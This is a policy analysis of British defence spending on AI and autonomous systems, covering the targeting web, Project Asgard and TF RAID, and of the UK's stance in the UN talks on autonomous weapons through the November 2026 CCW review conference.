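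Faster machines also put pressure on the people who check their output. Suppose finding the launcher and passing on its position used to take 50 minutes, and the human checks took 10. If software cuts the 50 minutes to two, the checks go from a sixth of the total time to five-sixths, so anyone told to speed the process up further will look at the checks first.

The digital targeting web that arrives in 2027 will be an early version. The MOD lists bringing it to "full operating capability" among its investments for 2030 to 2035, when the ministry plans to spend at least £17 billion on the web and the networks it runs on.

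### What Project Asgard has shown

Project Asgard is the Army's contribution to the web and probably the closest thing Britain has to a working version. It connects drones, other sensors and AI to artillery, missiles and attack drones, so that units can find and hit targets further away. The Army calls this "recce-strike". British forces in Estonia already use it. The MOD has spent more than £100 million on Asgard and plans to spend another £370 million over four years.

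Elements of Asgard took part in Exercise Spring Storm in Estonia in May 2025. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) reports that more than 2,500 British soldiers and 300 vehicles deployed, and that the Army spent over four weeks there. The MOD states that Asgard reduces the time needed to detect, decide and strike, and that it is making the Army faster at this "than any adversary", but it gives no times for either side and no figures for how often the system identified a target correctly.

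The best-known claim is that the Army will become ten times more lethal. The Strategic Defence Review presented this as an ambition, with "a conventional armoured brigade model" as the baseline. It separately recommended that the MOD create and track a measure of lethality. The investment plan repeats the tenfold figure without saying how the MOD will measure it or how much progress the Army has made.

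A reasonable test would be to have the same brigade fight the same opponent with and without Asgard, and count the targets destroyed, the time taken and the brigade's own losses. It should also count mistaken strikes, because if the error rate stays the same, a force that hits ten times as many targets makes ten times as many mistakes.

A year later, Barrons was positive about the Army's ideas but more guarded about the rest. In Forces News' *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative*, he credited the Army with "a great narrative" and a clear understanding of the new way of fighting, though the article also reports problems.

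The lack of results supports Action on Armed Violence's complaint about secrecy. The government says some programmes are too sensitive to describe and it briefs bodies such as the National Audit Office on them privately. It has also promised Parliament a yearly update on the investment plan, starting by July 2027. This is a decent answer on spending, but it does much less to show whether the targeting software works, since auditors mainly look at cost and delivery. The MOD has good reason to hide exact strike times from Russia, but it could publish how it tests for mistaken identification without revealing much that is sensitive.

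### What the £5 billion buys

The DIP covers the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 and totals £298 billion. Its headline figure for autonomy, "over £5bn", is for autonomous systems alone. An earlier £5 billion package, from June 2025, combined more than £4 billion for autonomous systems with nearly £1 billion for lasers and similar weapons, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. Janes reported that more than £2 billion of that package's autonomy money was new.

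The 2025 sum was for the whole Parliament, which began in July 2024, while the 2026 sum runs to March 2030, so the £1 billion difference between them does not show how much extra money autonomy gained. Actual spending is a better comparison. In *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation*, the Ministry of Defence puts its spending on uncrewed systems since July 2024 at just over £450 million. That is less than £250 million a year, against an average of at least £1.25 billion a year under the plan. The two categories may not match exactly, but the planned increase is roughly fivefold.

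The priced items in the plan's list of autonomous systems add up to about £4.8 billion, around three-fifths of it for naval systems. The two largest items are at least £1.3 billion for a "hybrid" fleet, in which new warships control uncrewed vessels carrying missiles and sensors, and £1.1 billion for robotic minehunting. Minehunting boats raise few of the usual worries about autonomous weapons, so the total is a poor guide to how many machines Britain will allow to use force.

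Armed systems get smaller sums. The MOD plans at least £210 million for one-way attack drones, £300 million to start a programme of autonomous jets that would fly with crewed fighters, and £400 million for cheap, expendable systems and weapons, mainly for land forces. Project NYX, at £220 million, is to deliver "up to 24 armed autonomous drones by 2030" to fly alongside the Army's Apache attack helicopters, a figure that sets no minimum. (Project CORVUS is also to deliver up to 24 drones, but those are for surveillance.) The MOD does not explain in the plan what NYX drones may do without a person's approval, so "autonomous" could mean anything from flying a route to choosing a target.

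### The targeting web and AI budgets

Accounts of the plan differ on whether the £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web is all new money. The plan presents it as total spending over four years and does not describe it as new or additional. A year earlier, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Defence Review oral statement* had promised more than £1 billion for the web, so a good part of the sum was already public.

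About £740 million of the £1.8 billion for the web may be new money. The MOD lists that amount for the web in the same chapter, under its "most transformative investments". For CORVUS, the equivalent list gives £310 million of additional money, while the table of total spending gives £450 million. The estimate for the web assumes that the MOD used the same method for both programmes, which it does not confirm.

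Some summaries of the plan also list £5 billion for drones and another £5 billion for AI. The plan contains only one such sum, the one for autonomous systems. Its AI chapter names four investments, worth £300 million in total, or about 0.1% of the four-year budget:

- £100 million for the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, the scheme to bring the most advanced models into defence, and "other enablers"
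- £80 million for software that helps Army commanders make decisions
- £20 million for AI that sorts through underwater surveillance data

The MOD is right that this understates its spending on AI, because much of the software is part of larger programmes such as the targeting web, Asgard and the autonomous jets. The plan's figures on novel technology include a broader line for "AI and autonomy", which rises from £380 million in 2026/27 to £1.3 billion in 2029/30 and totals about £3.6 billion. That line does not separate AI from autonomy, and it presumably overlaps with the £5 billion, so adding the two would count some projects twice.

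About 70% of the £3.6 billion falls in the last two years. The MOD warns in its notes that the figures are "indicative" and not binding, and that it may delay, change or cancel programmes. Money planned for 2029 is the easiest to cut, particularly with an election due by then.

### The June 2026 letter and the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce

On 10 June, three weeks before the plan came out, the Ministry of Defence's five most senior leaders wrote to everyone in defence. They argued that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries or lose its advantage in operations. They asked staff to "be bold" and announced a new team to set the pace of adoption.

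That team is the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or TF RAID. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, which should help it get past the divided ownership of AI that the MOD admitted to in 2022. It works on four problems:

- combining intelligence from many sources fast enough to support decisions and predictions
- understanding the electromagnetic environment, meaning radio, radar and jamming, in places where the enemy disrupts signals
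- automating parts of military planning, so that staff can produce and change plans more quickly
- using swarms of AI-enabled drones to operate in larger numbers than people could control one by one

The taskforce works in sprints of six to nine months. Its £100 million, which the MOD treats as the AI investment fund that the reviewers asked for, comes to £25 million a year across all four problems. This is enough for trials and small purchases but hardly enough to equip whole brigades, so the results will depend on whether the services pay to expand what works. In *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, the UK Ministry of Defence promises to judge success by "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated". This is a good principle, and applying it will require the kind of measurement that has so far not been published for Asgard. The same page lists the DAIC as the "Defence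 AI and Autonomy Centre", so the MOD uses both that name and the older one, which the investment plan keeps.

### Frontier models and dependence on the United States

The most ambitious technical aim in the letter is to make frontier AI models, the most capable ones, usable "as soon as possible across all classifications". An ordinary office can reach these models over the internet, but a Secret network has to stay separate from it, so the MOD needs approved computers that can run the models inside the network and a supplier willing to allow that. The plan describes computing power as "a critical limiting factor", so the Secret Cloud's delays matter for this aim as well as for targeting.

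The leaders also promised to work with the US government to help Britain get access to American frontier models. They promised to look for a way of buying AI that "avoids vendor lock-in", with modular systems that can use models from several suppliers, including small British firms.

Critics of the expansion worry about dependence on American suppliers, and the modular approach only partly addresses this. It could let the MOD replace a company that raises its prices or performs badly, but if the best models are all American, switching would not help if the US government restricted access. The MOD's promise to negotiate with the US government shows it knows that permission is not automatic. The government has responded by also investing in British AI firms, skills and computing. It calls the targeting web "sovereign" but does not explain whether this covers the models inside it. A more convincing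 safeguard would be to require that any model used in targeting keep running on British computers if its supplier withdraws, or that units be able to work without it, but neither the letter nor the plan includes such a rule.

### Testing, and the strategy still to come

On safety, the leaders committed to exploring ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task" with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Testing for "any task" is the difficult part. A general test can show whether a model leaks secrets or follows harmful instructions, but whether it can safely summarise intelligence for a targeting team depends on the team, the data and the consequences of an error. JSP 936 therefore ties testing to the conditions of use. The institute's work could save projects from repeating basic checks, but it could not replace testing under those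 conditions.

Action on Armed Violence also criticises weak safeguards. The government can cite JSP 936 and the £310 million Uncrewed Systems Centre, whose duties include common assurance methods and a route through regulation for autonomous systems. The investment plan also promised clear frameworks for dependable and responsible AI, which it called critical to keeping public trust. But none of the four sums in the AI chapter is specifically for testing, while the taskforce has money and a mandate to move quickly. The criticism seems fair as a description of priorities, though it does not show that any particular system is unsafe.

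Those frameworks are supposed to accompany a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, presumably the successor to the 2022 strategy, which the MOD had meant to refresh around mid-2024. The leaders promised the new approach in the letter, along with detailed action plans from each part of defence, and the MOD was still promising it in the investment plan on 30 June. John Healey signed the letter as Defence Secretary, but Dan Jarvis held the post by the time of the plan.

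The MOD has given AI tools to at least 20,000 users and is trying out agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Its leaders also plan to add AI to civil servants' objectives. A freedom of information request has shown that the MOD keeps no central record of AI's use in policy documents and relies on users to check what the software produces. This is sensible for a single memo, but across 20,000 users it leaves the MOD unable to tell how often the checks fail or whether the tools save any time.

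## Britain's position on autonomous weapons, up to the Geneva conference of November 2026

Until 2022, British military doctrine used the word "autonomous" only for systems that nobody had built. Such a system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action without relying on human oversight. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark contrasted this with the broader definition that the US government has used since 2012, which covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, adopted a similar definition in 2021.

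The Israeli-made Harpy flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It is autonomous under the Red Cross definition because nobody has to approve the attack, but not under the old British definition, because it follows a fixed rule and cannot understand what its commander wants to achieve. The same is true of a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles in automatic mode. A treaty on "autonomous weapons" would therefore cover both weapons under the Red Cross definition and neither under the old British one. The British definition let ministers say that Britain had no autonomous weapons and planned none.

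States can define autonomous weapons broadly without banning them all. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot predict, and to restrict the others, for example by limiting the types of target and the area and duration of use. The Harpy attacks radars, so it would probably face restrictions rather than a ban.

The MOD dropped the old definition in 2022 without adopting a new one. Two years later, the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* explained that "fully autonomous" weapons are those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. This describes how people manage a weapon, whereas the Red Cross definition describes what the weapon does. A Harpy that a trained crew launches within set limits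 might be acceptable, while an identical one launched without them would be "fully autonomous". Enemark doubts that such limits are enough. A Harpy may still be within its permitted area and time when people come close to the radar after launch, and its users apparently cannot always call it off.

### The Lords inquiry and the government's reply

Enemark gave this evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. The committee accepted that AI could make weapons faster and more accurate, and might reduce casualties. But it had heard "significant concerns" about whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law. It also found that real-world training data was limited in quantity and quality, and that it might be impossible to test a weapon in every situation it could encounter.

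The UK government replied to each recommendation the following February, in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It agreed with much of the report in principle but rejected the proposed definitions outright. The committee had asked it to adopt roughly the Red Cross definition for "fully" autonomous weapons, and to call a weapon "partially" autonomous if it can identify and engage targets with some independence. The government feared that campaigners and other states would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it called a threat to British defence interests. It also objected that the committee's wording was based on what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it, so a ban might cover a weapon that its users never allowed to act autonomously.

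The second objection has some force, since many weapons have an automatic mode that their crews can leave switched off. The first is weaker, because a state can evidently define these weapons without conceding a ban. The United States has had a broad definition since 2012 and is still one of the main opponents of a treaty.

The committee wanted Britain to commit to "meaningful human control" in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys. The government said it had already made this commitment, through context-appropriate human involvement. It added that a battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment". Critics of the 2022 policy had wanted a similar distinction in the rules, but the government offered it as an illustration and set no tighter conditions for towns. The committee had also asked for thresholds that would trigger a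 fresh legal review when a weapon goes on learning after deployment. The government replied that a new review "would be appropriate" after material changes, but did not say how large a change would count.

The committee was most worried about nuclear weapons, where it thought AI errors and the risk of escalation were particularly dangerous. It wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The government repeated its 2022 pledge to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to match it. It neither endorsed nor explicitly rejected the prohibition, which would go much further than the pledge.

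The committee proposed that independent, experienced executives overhaul how the MOD buys AI, with clear criteria for each system and regular audits after deployment. The government pointed to reforms already under way and committed only to "examine options", which might include an independent body. It promised to publish the minutes and membership of its AI ethics panel, and said that weapons were already within the panel's remit, although the panel had played no part in writing the 2022 policy on them.

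The committee also called for the "swift agreement" of an effective international instrument prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The government replied that existing law already prohibited such weapons, and that talks should continue under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

### Why the forum matters

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980. It consists of a general convention and five protocols, each regulating one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. States added the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. They began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts now drafts text for them to consider.

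States decide by consensus at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), so any one of them can block a decision, even a procedural one. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, described two annual CCW meetings in November 2026 that ended without adopting an agenda. Russia had demanded limits on when observers such as the European Union could speak. Britain objected that moving observers to the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add".

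Britain still regards the CCW's consensus rule as "crucial". In its 2024 submission, the United Kingdom argued that all countries likely to develop autonomous weapons must take part in negotiating any rules, because the rules need to apply to all of them. A treaty that Russia and the United States ignored would leave out two of the states that matter most. But the consensus rule also lets either of them block a treaty, so insisting on the CCW in practice limits any agreement to what its least willing member will accept.

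Britain also argues that there is "no gap" in humanitarian law. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, requires states to review new weapons and holds commanders responsible, whatever technology they use. Britain therefore wants states to spell out how the existing rules apply, and to agree good practice for testing, training and the division of work between people and machines.

### British proposals, votes and silences

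In a 2018 statement to the General Assembly, the UK government said it opposed "a legal instrument or ban that would prejudice legitimate technological advances". Its later proposals were more constructive but remained within existing law. In 2022 it suggested that the expert group write an authoritative statement of how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with agreed best practice. In March 2023 it joined the United States and other allies in proposing "Draft Articles", which included measures to prevent weapons that by their nature could not be used lawfully. That May it joined 51 other states in stating that humanitarian law automatically prohibits some weapons and that people must remain involved and accountable.

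Later in 2023, Britain joined the consensus on a new mandate for the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the text of a briefing by its representative, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". "Instrument" can mean a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so states could all start drafting even if they disagreed about the result.

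Many states also wanted the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, to take up the subject. *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, by the campaign group Article 36, urged British ministers to support this because the CCW talks had stalled. In December 2023 Britain voted for the first Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. It has not opposed any of the yearly resolutions since then. On 29 October 2026 an Assembly committee voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The word "instrument" again left the legal form open, so even a British vote in favour would not have committed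 Britain to a particular form.

British diplomats have been much keener on the CCW than on the Assembly. Discussions expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. At the New York talks in May, Britain helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW "the international community's best opportunity to make progress". In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36 accuses Britain of trying to shut down discussion outside Geneva. Britain could also have been sincerely worried about rival processes, but its behaviour that autumn made this explanation less convincing.

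On 5 September 2025, 42 states declared in the CCW that the expert group's draft was ready for negotiation. They included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not Britain. The declaration did not commit anyone to a particular treaty text, and it concerned the CCW, the forum Britain preferred. In November an MP asked whether the government supported treaty negotiations in 2027. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty praised the CCW and its existing mandate but did not say yes or no. In a working paper the same month, the United Kingdom (2025) described a "significant step change" in the quality of the talks but again did not ask for negotiations.

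### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026 and adopted a report by consensus. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records the chair's summary of the agreed elements. They described what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirmed that humanitarian law applies, required human judgement and control, and covered ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable, but they were still not a draft treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

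At that meeting, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. Russia saw no need for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. Britain "warmly" welcomed the report and hoped for "a new mandate" that could win broad support, but did not say whether this should be a mandate to negotiate.

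Several proposals were under discussion by November. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that seven countries, including Austria, Ireland and Brazil, wanted a draft protocol within a year, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Britain, France and Germany reportedly took a middle position, backing negotiations without deciding in advance whether the result would be legally binding.

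Support for a binding instrument was wide. By the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states backed one halfway through the conference. The campaign's worldwide figure is 130, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. But under the consensus rule those numbers could not decide the outcome. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how delegates weakened the central sentence of the mandate in an effort to win over the two main opponents:

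| Stage | What the draft asked the expert group to do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's original proposal | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate", either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
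| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" to the end, and its head of delegation said Moscow had sent no instructions allowing it. The final text gives states two years to develop the instrument but does not settle whether it will be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that favours new law called this "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

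Løvold, a critic of the consensus rule, concluded that Russia and the United States now have a veto over any move towards binding rules in the CCW, though they already had one. The majority failed to secure an agreed goal, such as a protocol, which would have made the veto more embarrassing to use. The new mandate does go a little further than the 2023 one, because the group must now work on the instrument itself rather than only on "elements" of one.

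### How far Britain moved

If the reports of its position in November are right, Britain accepted negotiations that, 14 months earlier, it had declined to call for. This brought it closer to France and Germany, but the change was more in procedure than in substance. The government has not withdrawn its claim that the law has no gap, and a state can support negotiations while hoping that they produce a non-binding text.

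Britain's 2018 statement also left more room for a treaty than its critics sometimes suggest, because it opposed an instrument that would hold back "legitimate" technology rather than all treaties. The Friday draft proposed an instrument that mainly restated existing law, which would look much like the document Britain had suggested in 2022. The conference therefore gave Britain a process it could support without changing its own standard for human involvement.

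### The case for a treaty and the case against

Supporters of a treaty agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but argue that it leaves too much for each state to interpret. For example, the law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets after its last contact with a person. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches". The campaign group Article 36 wants common rules to protect the role of human judgement. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which it considers critical for protecting civilians. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has also called for such a ban, but the draft elements do not contain one.

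The government says its commitment to meaningful human control derives from international law, which gives these critics an argument for a treaty. If the law does require such control, a treaty stating the requirement would add little to Britain's obligations and would make it harder for less careful states to claim they had no such obligation. If it does not, the law has a gap, at least on the point that matters most to the campaigners.

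The government could reply that a treaty might go further. Negotiators could choose a definition that caught useful defensive systems, or ban some of the armed drones the MOD plans to buy. The government has also warned that adversaries would use legal limits to hold back responsible states while ignoring the limits themselves. This risk is real, particularly because compliance with such a treaty would be hard to check. Enemark notes that some systems could be switched from human to AI control in an instant, and an inspector who saw one under human control would learn little about how it would be used in battle.

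But these are mostly reasons to care about what a treaty contains. Britain would give up much less under a treaty that allowed automatic missile defences and put limits on weapons that search for targets than under a ban on everything the Red Cross definition covers.

Britain also argues that autonomy could protect civilians by giving commanders better evidence more quickly. Enemark sets out a related argument, that machines do not commit atrocities out of fear or anger, but he replies that a machine can recognise the shape of a rifle without being able to judge who is carrying it and why. Faster weapons might also make conflicts escalate before anyone understands what is happening. In a 2025 paper on military AI, the United Kingdom similarly warned that the technology may "compress decision times dramatically" and that operators may trust its output too much. Whether the benefits outweigh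 these dangers will depend on the weapon and the setting. The possible benefits are a reason to permit some autonomous weapons, but they don't show that states can do without common limits.

National standards have the clear advantage of already existing. JSP 936 binds British project teams now, while the new CCW instrument may take two years or never appear. But the MOD can rewrite its own directive, outsiders can see little of how it applies the rules, and the rules place no duty on any other country. National standards are worth having with or without a treaty, so they are a weak reason to oppose one.

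The hardest question is whether a treaty would be worthwhile without the major military powers. The Norwegian Red Cross has urged countries to prepare a process outside the CCW, modelled on the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Britain belongs to both, and in its November 2025 working paper it called them "a crucial part of the humanitarian disarmament architecture", although Russia and the United States never joined. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that rules on autonomous weapons need everyone to take part. Britain also notes in the paper that more states will soon be bound only by the CCW's weaker rules on mines, which is a warning for supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states, all of which feel threatened by Russia, have left the mine ban.
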